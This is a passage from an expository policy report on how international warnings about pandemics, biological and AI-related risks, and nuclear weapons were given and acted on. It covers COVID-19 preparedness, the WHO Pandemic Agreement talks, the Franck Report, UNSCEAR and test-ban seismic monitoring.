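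International bodies had almost no part in giving the warning or holding the evidence. The closest was the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a Geneva non-profit that grew out of the Nuclear Threat Initiative's work. It agreed to hold the study's sensitive data and decide which researchers may see them, so that others can check the study without everyone having access. It works internationally, but governments neither created it nor control it. The Biological Weapons Convention had nobody to receive a confidential scientific report, and the UN AI Panel had no members until February 2026.

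It probably helped that the researchers did not go to a treaty body first. Because such a body decides by consensus, governments could have argued for months about who should see the details, and each additional reader would have made a leak more likely. A small group that can keep a secret and change the software is better suited to this stage.

Governments can contribute more once the update exists. Screening is voluntary in much of the world, and better software makes no difference at a supplier that does not screen its orders. The International Organization for Standardization published a standard for DNA makers in 2024 that covers screening, but it cannot compel anyone to follow it. In November 2026 Homeland Security News Wire listed a report in *Science* that the United States had imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, to "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts. A buyer can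 still look for a supplier in a country without such rules. Closing that gap would require governments to agree on minimum screening, which they could do without knowing how anyone had got past the old software.

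## Pandemic preparedness before and after COVID-19

Warnings about natural pandemics are easier to judge than those about AI and biological weapons, because a pandemic has since happened. In the two years before COVID-19, international experts twice told governments that a severe new disease could spread around the world. The experts were right about the danger and roughly right about its scale, but governments funded little of what they had asked for. WHO declared an emergency within a month of the first public sign of the outbreak, and most governments waited about six more weeks before taking strong action.

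### Disease X

WHO began its R&D Blueprint in 2015, during the West African Ebola epidemic, to make tests, treatments and vaccines available sooner after an outbreak starts. The Blueprint includes a list of the diseases that most urgently need research. *The WHO R&D Blueprint* (Si Mehand, Al-Shorbaji and colleagues, 2018) describes how a committee revised this list in February 2018, after WHO had asked more than 90 experts for suggestions. The committee scored the shortlisted diseases on criteria such as severity and spread between people, discussed the scores and settled on eight entries. Seven covered known diseases, including Ebola, Zika, SARS and MERS. The eighth, "Disease X", stood for a serious international epidemic caused by a pathogen not yet known to make people ill.

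Disease X is almost impossible to fault as a forecast, because any new epidemic disease would fit it. Si Mehand and colleagues state that the list does not aim to predict the next epidemic. WHO wanted funders to pay for research that would help against many diseases, including unknown ones. Anthony Fauci, then director of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, told CNN (2018) that what hits us is more often than not something we did not anticipate.

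The committee had also come close to listing a category that describes COVID-19 well. Its shortlist included SARS "and other highly pathogenic coronaviral diseases", but members preferred to list specific diseases and narrowed the entry to SARS and MERS. They called the other dangerous coronaviruses a major threat that WHO should watch and consider again at the next review.

Too few experts had proposed monkeypox, now called mpox, for it to reach the shortlist, but participants raised it at the meeting and stressed its risks. WHO has since declared two international mpox emergencies, so in this case participants identified a threat through open discussion that the nominations had missed.

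### The Monitoring Board's warning

WHO and the World Bank set up the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board in 2018 to check how ready the world was for health emergencies. Its 15 members serve as individuals. Its first leaders were Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former prime minister of Norway and former head of WHO, and Elhadj As Sy of the Red Cross. The board's *A World at Risk* (September 2019) warned of "a very real threat" of a fast-moving respiratory pandemic that could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world economy.

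The Board based these figures on a repeat of the 1918 influenza pandemic. Influenza was also the main worry of WHO's head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus. In his launch speech, *Global Preparedness Board Annual Report Launch* (2019), he said the next influenza pandemic was a matter of "when, not whether".

Tedros has since linked the coronavirus pandemic to more than 20 million excess deaths between 2020 and 2023 and to losses of over $10 trillion, according to Gulf News' *World leaders renew commitment to pandemic preparedness*. The death toll was between a quarter and two-fifths of the Board's figure. The economic loss was more than three times the World Bank's $3 trillion estimate for a pandemic like that of 1918, though the two sums may cover different costs or numbers of years. The warning was fairly accurate for one about a disease that did not yet exist. It came only three and a half months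 ahead, but the timing was a coincidence, because the Board had given no date or probability.

The Board asked for seven actions and set indicators of progress by September 2020. It wanted heads of government to fund preparedness every year and appoint a national coordinator with real authority. It asked donors to invest in vaccines, antiviral drugs and extra factory capacity, and all countries to share the genomes of new pathogens immediately. It also wanted WHO to develop intermediate triggers so that governments would act before a full international emergency.

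Most countries would have needed to spend one or two dollars per person per year to reach an acceptable level of preparedness. By comparison, the $10 trillion loss is about $1,300 for every person alive in 2020. Better preparation would not have prevented all of that loss, but even a small reduction would have paid for many years of preparation.

### What governments had funded by the end of 2019

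By July 2019, 59 countries had written national plans for health emergencies and 51 had worked out what the plans would cost, but no country had fully funded one. Only about a third of countries had the basic capacities that international rules required, such as laboratories and disease surveillance.

WHO's own emergency fund was also short of money. The Board wanted it to have $100 million a year, but WHO's published accounts show it received $40.0 million in 2018 and $51.3 million in 2019. According to WHO's results report, the fund spent $83 million in 2019, much more than it received that year. The Board found that the response to Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo had already emptied the fund.

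The Board also asked donors to include explicit commitments on preparedness when they next refilled the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries. The World Bank's *Global Community Renews Commitment to the World's Poorest Countries with $82 Billion* (2019) announced the new funding that December and listed jobs, gender, fragility, climate and good governance as its main themes. Poor countries could spend some of this money on preparedness, but the Board had predicted that most would choose more immediate needs. The World Bank also ran an insurance scheme for epidemics, but the Board judged that it was not working because its payout conditions were too strict. A redesigned version was due in mid-2020.

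Vaccine research did better. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which several governments and charities had founded in 2017, had raised $750 million by June 2019.

Three months is too short to judge how governments responded to a report. But the Board had also reviewed the recommendations that earlier panels made after the 2009 influenza pandemic and the Ebola epidemic. It found that governments had carried out many of them poorly or not at all. The Board called this a "cycle of panic and neglect", in which spending rises during a scare and falls once people forget it. A year later, during the pandemic, the Board concluded that little progress had been made on any of its seven actions, as Firstpost's *World has made little progress to prepare for future pandemics* reports.

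### How the international alarm works

The International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, set the rules for raising an alarm. The old version required governments to report only a few diseases, such as cholera and plague. China was slow to tell WHO about SARS in 2002 and 2003, and in 2005 governments revised the Regulations to cover any dangerous health event, whatever its cause.

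A government that learns of an unusual outbreak has 48 hours to assess it by answering four questions. Is the effect on public health serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries? Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade? If the answer to at least two is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours. Governments must always report a few diseases, including smallpox and SARS.

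WHO can also act on news reports and other unofficial sources. It asks the government concerned to verify them, and the government should give a first reply within 24 hours. This was a large change from the old rules, but WHO still cannot send inspectors without permission or punish a government that stays silent.

If an event looks serious enough, WHO's Director-General calls an emergency committee of outside experts. They advise on whether it is a "public health emergency of international concern", and the Director-General decides. A declaration lets WHO recommend measures to governments, which may ignore them, but it does not automatically release any large sum of money.

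The Regulations require governments to report outbreaks but give them very little reward for doing so. In November 2021 South African scientists quickly reported the Omicron variant, and within days dozens of countries had restricted flights from southern Africa. Another government that finds a new variant may wait for more evidence before reporting it, for fear of similar restrictions.

### From Wuhan to a pandemic

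After SARS, China built a system for reporting pneumonia of unknown cause. Hospitals in Wuhan used it on 29 December 2019 to identify four linked patients. WHO learned of the cases two days later from public sources, including a statement on the city health authority's website, before it received any formal notification.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | WHO staff see reports of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan |
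| 1 January 2020 | WHO asks China to verify them |
| 3 January | China gives WHO details of 44 cases |
| 11 January | Scientists publish the virus's genome |
| 13 January | Thailand confirms the first case outside China |
| 20 January | China confirms that the virus spreads between people |
| 22–23 January | The emergency committee splits, and WHO does not declare an emergency |
| 30 January | WHO declares an emergency, with 98 known cases outside China |
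| 11 March | WHO describes the outbreak as a pandemic, with about 37,000 known cases outside China |

Some of the delay in responding to COVID-19 occurred in China in early January 2020. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by about 2 January, but the genome became public nine days later, when Edward Holmes, a virologist in Sydney, posted it for a team in Shanghai. Police in Wuhan also reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues.

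When the emergency committee first met, several members thought it was too early for a declaration, partly because there was no level of alert below a full emergency. The Monitoring Board's intermediate triggers, which WHO had not yet developed, would have given them another option.

WHO later asked an Independent Panel, led by the former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark and the former Liberian president Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, to review what had happened. In May 2021 the panel concluded that WHO could have declared the emergency by 22 January 2020. But it found that more time was lost after the declaration, in what it called the "lost month" of February, when too many countries chose to wait and see.

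The case numbers support the panel's emphasis. Known cases outside China rose from 98 to about 37,000 in the 41 days after the declaration, doubling about every five days. At that rate, cases would have doubled less than twice in the eight days between 22 and 30 January, compared with more than eight times in the following six weeks. Some of the increase came from more testing, so the virus may have spread more slowly than these figures suggest, but the second delay was still about five times as long as the first.

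Many governments acted only after WHO called COVID-19 a pandemic on 11 March 2020. The word had no legal force under the International Health Regulations at the time, and WHO had already issued the formal alert, a public health emergency of international concern, in January.

### The slower alarm over Ebola

WHO reported an Ebola outbreak in Guinea on 23 March 2014. Within days Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, warned that the outbreak's spread was unprecedented, and in June it said the outbreak was out of control. WHO declared an emergency on 8 August, 138 days after its first report, by which time nearly 1,000 people had died. For COVID-19 the same interval was 30 days.

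Internal messages that the Associated Press published in 2015 show that WHO officials had worried that declaring an emergency over Ebola in West Africa would anger the affected governments and harm their economies. Critics had also accused WHO of overreacting to the 2009 influenza pandemic. The Ebola epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people, and the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board put its economic and social cost at $53 billion.

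Governments did much more after the 2014 Ebola declaration than after the one in January 2020. Within about two months of the Ebola declaration, the United States and Britain were sending troops to build treatment centres, and the UN had created its first emergency health mission. One likely reason is that rich countries could fight Ebola abroad with soldiers, doctors and money, whereas acting in February 2020 meant disrupting their own economies before most of their citizens had seen a case.

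Ebola also led to reforms including WHO's emergency programme, its emergency fund, the R&D Blueprint and the Monitoring Board. The emergency programme probably helped the alarm come faster in 2020, but none of these reforms could make a government act on the alarm.

### Testing the Global Health Security Index

In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Johns Hopkins University and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the first Global Health Security Index, which rated 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The average score was about 40. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9. Both then suffered some of the worst early COVID-19 death tolls among rich countries, while New Zealand, in 35th place, had recorded only about 50 deaths by the end of 2021.

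Several early studies found that the index did not predict how well countries coped, and in some, countries with higher scores had more recorded deaths per person. These comparisons were unfair because countries with good laboratories and records count more of their deaths and tend to have older populations, in which COVID-19 kills more people.

Suppose a well-prepared country loses 300 people per 100,000 and records every death, while a poorly prepared country loses 200 but records only 20. The first country's official death rate is fifteen times as high as the second's, but its true rate is only one and a half times as high. If its older population would by itself have tripled the death rate, then after adjusting for age its death rate is half the other country's.

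A 2022 study in *The Lancet* addressed both problems by estimating the true numbers of infections and deaths in 177 countries and adjusting for age. It still found no meaningful link between the index and how countries fared. Trust was more closely linked to outcomes, with lower infection rates where people trusted their government and one another. The study estimated that raising trust in other people everywhere to the level of a high-trust country could have cut infections by about 40%. That estimate assumes that trust itself caused the lower infection rates, which a comparison between countries cannot prove.

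The best defence of the index came in 2023, when Jorge Ledesma, Jennifer Nuzzo and colleagues compared countries' excess deaths (deaths above the normal level) with the number expected for their age structure. Countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths relative to that number. The index's "risk environment" category, which includes political and social conditions, had the strongest link to better outcomes, so this result partly agrees with the *Lancet* study.

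This defence is only moderately convincing. The link did not appear when the team used estimates of excess deaths from WHO or *The Economist*, and some team members worked for organisations that had produced the index. Simple rankings of recorded deaths probably gave the index a worse reputation than it deserved, but nobody has shown that its overall score reliably predicts results.

An overall score can mislead because strengths in some areas can hide weaknesses in others. The United States, for example, had excellent laboratories and detailed plans but ranked 175th for access to healthcare. The index was also limited to measuring what governments could do, and could not measure whether leaders would use those abilities in time.

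### Failures of foresight and of action

Before COVID-19, many national plans assumed that the next pandemic would be influenza, which spreads so fast that officials saw little point in containing it for long. Britain's public inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Early advice also underestimated how often people would pass on COVID-19 before they had symptoms. Better foresight might have prevented these mistakes, although a plan for testing, protective equipment and extra hospital beds would have helped against either disease.

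In early 2020, governments' inaction did more damage than a lack of information. The strongest evidence is that countries with the same information acted so differently. South Korea and the United States confirmed their first cases within about a day of each other. After a deadly MERS outbreak in 2015, South Korea had changed its law to allow emergency approval of new tests. It approved its first COVID-19 test on 4 February and was soon testing thousands of people a day. In the United States, a fault in the government's test kits and restrictions on other laboratories delayed widespread testing until March.

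By the end of 2021, the United States had recorded more than twenty times as many COVID-19 deaths per person as South Korea. Testing explains only part of the difference. South Koreans were also more willing to wear masks, and the country vaccinated most adults before its largest wave. South Korea had changed its rules after recent experience of a similar disease, but it did not have a better forecast than the United States.

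The warnings had more effect on vaccine research than on public health. Because MERS was on WHO's priority list, funders had paid for work on coronavirus vaccines before 2020. Researchers at Oxford adapted a method they had already tried against MERS, and American researchers had learned from work on MERS how to stabilise the protein that most COVID-19 vaccines use. Britain began vaccinating the public in December 2020, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. Vaccines against earlier new diseases had all taken much longer.

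The difference probably lies in who had to act. A few funders and laboratories could start vaccine research with a modest budget and without asking anyone to change their behaviour. Preparing hospitals and public health services required almost 200 governments to spend money every year in case of a pandemic, which might not happen while they were in office.

### New rules after COVID-19

Governments responded by amending the International Health Regulations again in 2024, and WHO (2025) reports that the amendments took effect on 19 September 2025. They created a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", which gives legal meaning to the word "pandemic", the word that finally prompted governments to act in March 2020. But they did not add the earlier, intermediate alert that the Monitoring Board had asked for. The United States rejected the amendments, so they do not bind it.

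WHO's members adopted a separate Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, after more than three years of talks. It covers prevention, research, manufacturing and supply. Its most important provision is a new sharing system. Manufacturers that join would offer WHO 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests they produce during a pandemic emergency, at least half of them free and the rest at affordable prices. WHO would distribute these supplies according to need.

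Governments have not finished the annex that will set out the details of that system. No country can sign the Agreement until they do, and 60 countries must then ratify it before it takes effect.

### The dispute over pathogens and benefits

The annex would settle what countries get for sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and their genetic data. Companies used to need a physical sample to make a vaccine, so a country that held one could bargain with it. Indonesia did this in 2007, when it stopped sharing H5N1 influenza samples because it could not afford the vaccines that companies would make from them. Governments resolved that dispute in 2011 with an agreement that covers only influenza.

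Genetic data has since weakened the bargaining position of countries that hold virus samples. In January 2020 the American company Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine without needing a sample, two days after scientists published the virus's genome. A country that publishes a genome may now be giving manufacturers most of what they need.

Developing countries therefore want companies to sign binding contracts before they get access. According to Buder's *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2026), more than 80 states proposed draft contracts in December 2025. The European Union and other industrialised countries objected that full obligations from the earliest stage of research would slow the work, burden small companies and encourage people to bypass the system.

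Countries also disagree about anonymity. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that developed countries want people to be able to use genetic sequences without identifying themselves. Nobody could then tell which company had used a country's data, so a promise to share the resulting vaccine would be very hard to enforce.

In July 2026 negotiators had two competing designs in front of them.

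| | African Group's Federated Model | EU's Hybrid Model |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls samples and data | The countries that provide them, through national and regional institutions | Existing laboratories and databases, under shared rules |
| How users get access | Under binding terms from the start | By different routes, with different conditions |
| Main aim | State control and early obligations | Flexibility and wide participation |

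Buder points out that both designs include a laboratory network coordinated by WHO, a permanent identifier for tracing each sample and its data, and legally binding contracts. When WHO's members extended the talks in May 2026, they also instructed negotiators to develop such contracts, so a system that relies only on voluntary promises is now unlikely.

The case for identifying users is strong. Laboratories shared millions of coronavirus sequences during the pandemic through GISAID, a database that requires users to register, so registration is compatible with fast research. The EU's objection to contracts is stronger, because a university laboratory that wants to develop a test should not have to negotiate for weeks. A standard contract that anyone could accept online, with payments or donations due only once a company has a product to sell, would meet much of this objection. Developing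 countries would still have to trust that someone would enforce the contract during a crisis, and rich governments have kept vaccines for their own citizens in past crises.

Governments also have to decide which pathogens the system covers. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) quotes a draft definition that includes any pathogen able to keep spreading among people and cause a pandemic emergency. Member states had not yet decided whether to add a list of examples or whether to leave out influenza. A closed list would be a mistake because it would exclude the next "Disease X", a pathogen not yet known to cause human disease.

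Positions had moved only a little by the autumn. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* that nearly every regional group that spoke at the opening of the September round called for contracts. Some delegations told Ramakrishnan's organisation, the Third World Network, that they saw no reason to rush when so much was at stake. In November, Indonesia said on behalf of a group of mostly developing countries that they did not want to depend on charity in the next pandemic, according to UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou to be considered for WHO group co-chair post*.

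The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 without an agreement. Tovar da Silva Nunes, the Brazilian ambassador who co-chairs the talks, spoke of significant progress on access and benefits. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that negotiators will meet again in January, February and March. As of 5 December, the annex remains unfinished, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the target. Even if governments meet that target, they will have agreed on the text more than seven years after COVID-19 began, and ratification will take longer.

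### The UN's 2026 meeting

The UN General Assembly held a special meeting on pandemics on 25 September 2026 and had hoped to adopt a declaration by consensus. The General Assembly's *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure* (2026), a draft from the summer, welcomed the Pandemic Agreement and looked forward to a timely end to the talks on its annex. The United States objected to the references to those talks and to what it called "divisive ideologies". The European Union wanted more accountability for spending, and Germany wanted a stronger focus on prevention, according to ETV Bharat's *UN Tries To Build Momentum On Pandemic Preparedness* (2026).

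The meeting ended without adopting the declaration, and the General Assembly put it to a vote on 12 October. allAfrica's *General Assembly Adopts Pandemic Declaration, but Not By Consensus* records 153 votes in favour and 3 against (Argentina, Israel and the United States), with New Zealand and Paraguay abstaining. Adoption needed only a majority, so the opponents could not block the declaration the way a single state can block decisions under the Biological Weapons Convention, but the declaration is not binding.

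The declaration also contains little that anyone could check. allAfrica's *'Now Countries Must Make Good On Their Words'* reports that a coalition of campaign groups, including Helen Clark's panel, welcomed the vote but found few concrete, measurable or time-bound commitments in the text. In this respect the declaration is weaker than the Monitoring Board's 2019 report, which gave each of its seven actions a deadline and a way to measure progress. The declaration does acknowledge that the world spends about $15 billion a year too little on preparedness. Governments will review it in about two years.

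On the day of the vote, WHO launched a five-year strategy for detecting new health threats within 24 hours. The earliest known COVID-19 patients fell ill in the first half of December 2019, so detecting the disease that quickly might have gained two or three weeks. Governments lost about twice as much time after the warning was issued.

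## Nuclear risks: scientific advice, test bans and accident reporting

Governments neglected most of the advice they received about pandemics, and they treated nuclear scientists similarly in 1945. Over the next fifty years, however, scientists helped governments reach several nuclear agreements. They had the most influence when they supplied something governments could use, such as shared measurements, a tested monitoring network or draft rules. These successes owed a lot to the scarcity of nuclear material and the difficulty of hiding nuclear explosions. AI models and biological knowledge are neither scarce nor easy to detect.

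### The Franck Report

In June 1945, five weeks before the first atomic test, seven Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago wrote a secret report for the US Secretary of War, with the physicist James Franck as their chairman. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) predicted that without an international agreement, a nuclear arms race would begin no later than the morning after the United States revealed its weapon. It estimated that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw level.

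The first estimate was almost exact. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had thought it might take twenty years. Wellerstein (2012) writes in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* that Groves was counting on buying up the world's nuclear ores to preserve an American monopoly. Franck's committee had already rejected that idea because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and was very unlikely to lack uranium. It also expected secrecy to fail, since Soviet physicists had understood the basic science by 1940.

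The second estimate was partly right. By late 1955 the Soviet Union had tested a full hydrogen bomb, but the United States still had about ten times as many warheads. The committee's darkest prediction, that an arms race was likely to lead to war, has not come true. The committee also thought the United States might have to scatter its industry and city populations so that no area of 500 square miles was worth attacking. It doubted that fear of retaliation would protect anyone, and probably underestimated how cautious that fear would make governments.

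The committee wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb to representatives of other countries, in a desert or on a barren island, before considering its use against Japan. They argued that a government that secretly built such a weapon and used it without warning would struggle to persuade others that it wanted the weapon abolished. They also gave the case against waiting, which was that other countries might already know about the project and trust the United States less for hiding it.

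The Franck report came too late to affect the decision. On 1 June, a committee of senior officials had recommended using the bomb on Japan without warning. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes how Arthur Compton, a scientific adviser to that committee, briefed the Chicago staff the next day, which prompted them to write the report. Franck's committee finished it on 11 June. Five days later, Compton and three other advisers told the government that they could suggest no demonstration likely to end the war.

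The warning then stayed secret until the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed it in May 1946, with cuts by Manhattan Project censors. Wellerstein found that some of the cuts had no technical justification. The censors removed a sentence warning that surprise use "may easily destroy all our chances of success" in reaching an agreement. They also blotted out a line, which Wellerstein later deciphered, in which the scientists feared that other nations might come to see the United States as a new Germany. Readers therefore missed part of the political argument just as governments were about to negotiate.

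### Why the control plans of 1946 failed

Franck's committee had suggested two ways to control the bomb. An international board could ration uranium ore, which would be simple but would rule out nuclear power, or it could allow unlimited production and track every pound of uranium from the mine onwards. In March 1946 a group led by Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, with Robert Oppenheimer as its leading scientist, went further and proposed an international authority that would itself run the mines and every dangerous plant. Only the authority could lawfully do such work, so a government that seized a plant would reveal its intentions well before it had a bomb.

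Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan, made it tougher. He told the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June that the authority must be able to punish violators and that no country should be able to veto the punishment. The United States would begin destroying its bombs once the system was fully working. According to EBSCO, a reference publisher, the Soviet Union insisted that the existing bombs be destroyed first. Each government asked the other to take the greater risk at the start. Less than three weeks after Baruch's speech, the United States tested another atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

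In December 1946 the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and it went no further.

Franck's committee had written that only a lack of trust, not a lack of desire for agreement, could prevent a deal. Soviet records suggest this was too hopeful. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway describes cables in which Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, worked on the Soviet position in detail. A Soviet scientific adviser had complained that the delegation looked weak because it seemed to oppose inspection altogether, and Stalin soon approved a proposal for international inspection bodies. But in August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build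 a bomb. Holloway thinks Stalin mainly wanted a reasonable-sounding alternative to the Baruch Plan, so that the United States would gain no political advantage from its nuclear monopoly.

Andrei Gromyko, who represented the Soviet Union on the commission, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. He added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his either. If Gromyko was right, Baruch's changes mattered less than people often suppose, because Stalin would also have rejected the gentler original plan.

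Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, draw a more encouraging lesson from the same years. After a shock as great as Hiroshima, senior officials seriously discussed ideas that would normally have seemed naive. But this openness was brief, and the plans depended on cooperation between two governments that were becoming enemies, a problem better science could not have solved.

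### Fallout and the UN radiation committee

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini spread radioactive fallout over hundreds of people, including the crew of a Japanese tuna boat. Japanese inspectors then found contaminated fish, and the news caused panic across Japan. The US National Academy of Sciences and the British Medical Research Council each studied the danger. In June 1956 both offered reassurance about genetic damage, but they disagreed strongly about how much cancer would result from strontium-90, a radioactive substance in fallout.

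Scientists had meanwhile proposed an international study. The UN General Assembly set up the Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) on 3 December 1955, with experts from 15 countries. Higuchi writes in *Political Fallout* that the United States and Britain sponsored it as a purely technical body to keep fallout separate from the question of a test ban. The UN AI Panel is similarly barred from prescribing policy.

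UNSCEAR published its first full report in August 1958. The N.Z. Press Association's *Stopping A-Tests Would Benefit Health* quotes the report's main findings. Even the smallest amounts of radiation were liable to cause genetic damage, and perhaps harm to the people exposed. A slow rise in radioactivity could injure many people before anyone identified the cause. The committee admitted that it might be overestimating or underestimating the danger, but advised great caution.

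Much of the disagreement arose because the risk to each person was tiny. UNSCEAR later estimated that the average dose from fallout peaked in 1963 at about 0.11 millisieverts a year, less than 5% of what people receive from natural sources. Radiation authorities commonly assume that risk rises in proportion to dose, with a 5% chance of a fatal cancer for each sievert (1,000 millisieverts). On that assumption, the dose from that one year would give each person about a 1 in 180,000 chance of dying from it, or nearly 18,000 deaths among 3.2 billion people. If very small doses do no harm, the number is zero. Officials who called the risk negligible and protesters who called it a massacre could both be honest, and nobody could have detected the extra deaths among many millions of other cancers.

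The Soviet Union wanted the committee to call for an immediate end to nuclear tests, but lost by ten votes to three. India proposed a sentence naming tests as the main cause of the current rise in contamination. It failed, with five countries in favour, five against and five abstaining. The United States voted for the Indian sentence, Britain opposed it and the Soviet Union abstained. The members eventually agreed to say that any step that reduced people's exposure would benefit health, and listed an end to contamination from nuclear explosions as one such step. They did not recommend a test ban, and said that decisions about this lay outside their work.

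### How much UNSCEAR contributed to the 1963 treaty

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States soon followed. In August 1963 all three signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allows them underground.

The official account, an anniversary article from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) titled *UNSCEAR*, credits the committee's reports of 1958 and 1962 with providing the scientific grounds for the treaty. Higuchi's account is less flattering but gives fallout an equally large role. In it, the United States and Britain used their superior research to steer UNSCEAR towards reassurance, but lost control of the argument when Japanese and Soviet scientists challenged them. The Soviet scientists' motives included helping their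 government's campaign for a test ban and defending genetics against a politically favoured pseudoscience at home. Other historians suspect that governments also used the committee to put off stronger measures.

During the pause in testing, residents and local scientists outside the committee, in places such as Minnesota and Wales, measured radioactivity in their own food. Some found unusually contaminated wheat and milk, and officials then had to admit that they had little scientific evidence for their reassurances.

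Another explanation for the treaty emphasises the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which brought the two superpowers close to nuclear war. History.com's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty signed* calls the crisis a major impetus for new talks. The crisis fits the timing better than fallout does, since UNSCEAR published its first report five years before governments signed the treaty.

Fallout is more useful for explaining what the treaty covered. According to the IAEA's history of the talks, they stalled over inspections. In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three inspections a year, fewer than the Americans wanted. Other countries could detect atmospheric tests from outside the tester's territory, so a ban on those needed no inspectors. It also dealt with fallout, the problem the public cared about most. American opponents of arms control had helped by developing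 underground testing, which contained the fallout and let the weapons programmes continue.

UNSCEAR therefore probably had more influence on the kind of ban governments chose in 1963 than on whether they agreed to one. The treaty worked well against fallout, and none of the countries that developed nuclear weapons after China did has tested one in the atmosphere. But it did little to slow the arms race. More than two-thirds of the roughly 2,000 nuclear tests in history took place after governments signed the treaty.

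### Pugwash and private talks

The Pugwash meetings, informal Cold War talks between scientists, grew out of the crisis of conscience among physicists after Hiroshima, according to a review published by H-Diplo, a network of diplomatic historians. The Pugwash organisation and Joseph Rotblat, one of its founders, shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize, but the prize is weak evidence that the organisation changed what governments did.

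The best evidence is an idea that can be traced from a meeting to official letters. At a Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists informally suggested that sealed, automatic earthquake detectors on each side's territory could reduce the need for foreign inspectors. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, took up the idea that December in the letter that offered two or three inspections. But it did not settle the argument over inspections, and the 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests.

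Matthew Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that private meetings between scientists helped change Soviet policy on missile defences. At these meetings in the 1960s, American scientists argued that such defences would push the other side to build more missiles. Soviet leaders at first thought the argument absurd, but in 1972 they signed a treaty limiting missile defences. The conversations probably helped the argument spread, but Pugwash's influence is hard to estimate because both governments also had reason to avoid the enormous cost of a race in defences. Soviet scientists needed their government's permission to attend, which made them less independent than the Americans but may have made them more useful, because officials at home listened to them.

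### A monitoring network built before the treaty

A complete test ban would have to cover underground explosions, which other countries can detect mainly by the waves they send through the earth. Analysts locate an event by comparing when the waves reach different seismic stations. They can usually distinguish an explosion from an earthquake by its depth and the types of waves it produces. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions close to the surface, while an earthquake happens when rock slips along a fault, sometimes hundreds of kilometres down. If the deeper-travelling waves from both are equally strong, the explosion's surface waves are weaker.

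In 1958 experts from eight countries met in Geneva and proposed about 180 posts to monitor nuclear tests. Governments never built them, but seismology improved, and by the late 1960s scientists could monitor tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963. There was still no complete ban, which suggests that detection was not the only obstacle.

According to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), Sweden circulated papers on monitoring a test ban in March 1976, and on 22 July the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts. The group was to work out how countries could cooperate in detecting and identifying seismic events. It did not have to negotiate a treaty or decide whether one was desirable, so governments that opposed a ban could let their scientists take part.

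The Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts lasted twenty years. Frode Ringdal was its scientific secretary throughout, and he directed the Norwegian seismological institute NORSAR for most of that time. The group had held 32 formal sessions by August 1991, about two a year, according to its *Progress Report to the Conference on Disarmament on the Thirty-Second Session* (1991). Its members came from rival governments, but they unanimously adopted their *Third Report to the Conference on Disarmament* (1984) while American and Soviet talks on nuclear weapons were suspended.

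The group tested its designs in three large trials.

| Trial | Date | Countries | What the participants tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Late 1984 | 37 | Sending short summaries of seismic signals over the world's weather communications network |
| Second | 1991 | 34 | Exchanging full recordings through four data centres |
| Third | From 1995 | About 60 | Sending continuous data to one centre near Washington |

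The second trial showed that four centres duplicated one another's work and spent time reconciling their results, so the group replaced them with one. Such faults are hard to find without a trial, and much easier to admit before a treaty exists, when no country can accuse another of exploiting them. *GSETT 3* set out the plan for the third trial, which was to collect and process data quickly under realistic operating conditions.

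Negotiations for a complete ban began in January 1994, after the Cold War had ended and several nuclear powers had paused their tests, and took only two and a half years. Ringdal (1996) wrote that seismic monitoring was the best developed of the four methods planned for the treaty, largely because of the group's work. The other three detect sound in the air, sound in the oceans and radioactive material. Negotiators adopted much of the group's design, including the single data centre. The centre sends its results to governments, which decide for themselves whether an event was a nuclear test. Countries can therefore share the measurements even when they would never agree on how to interpret them.

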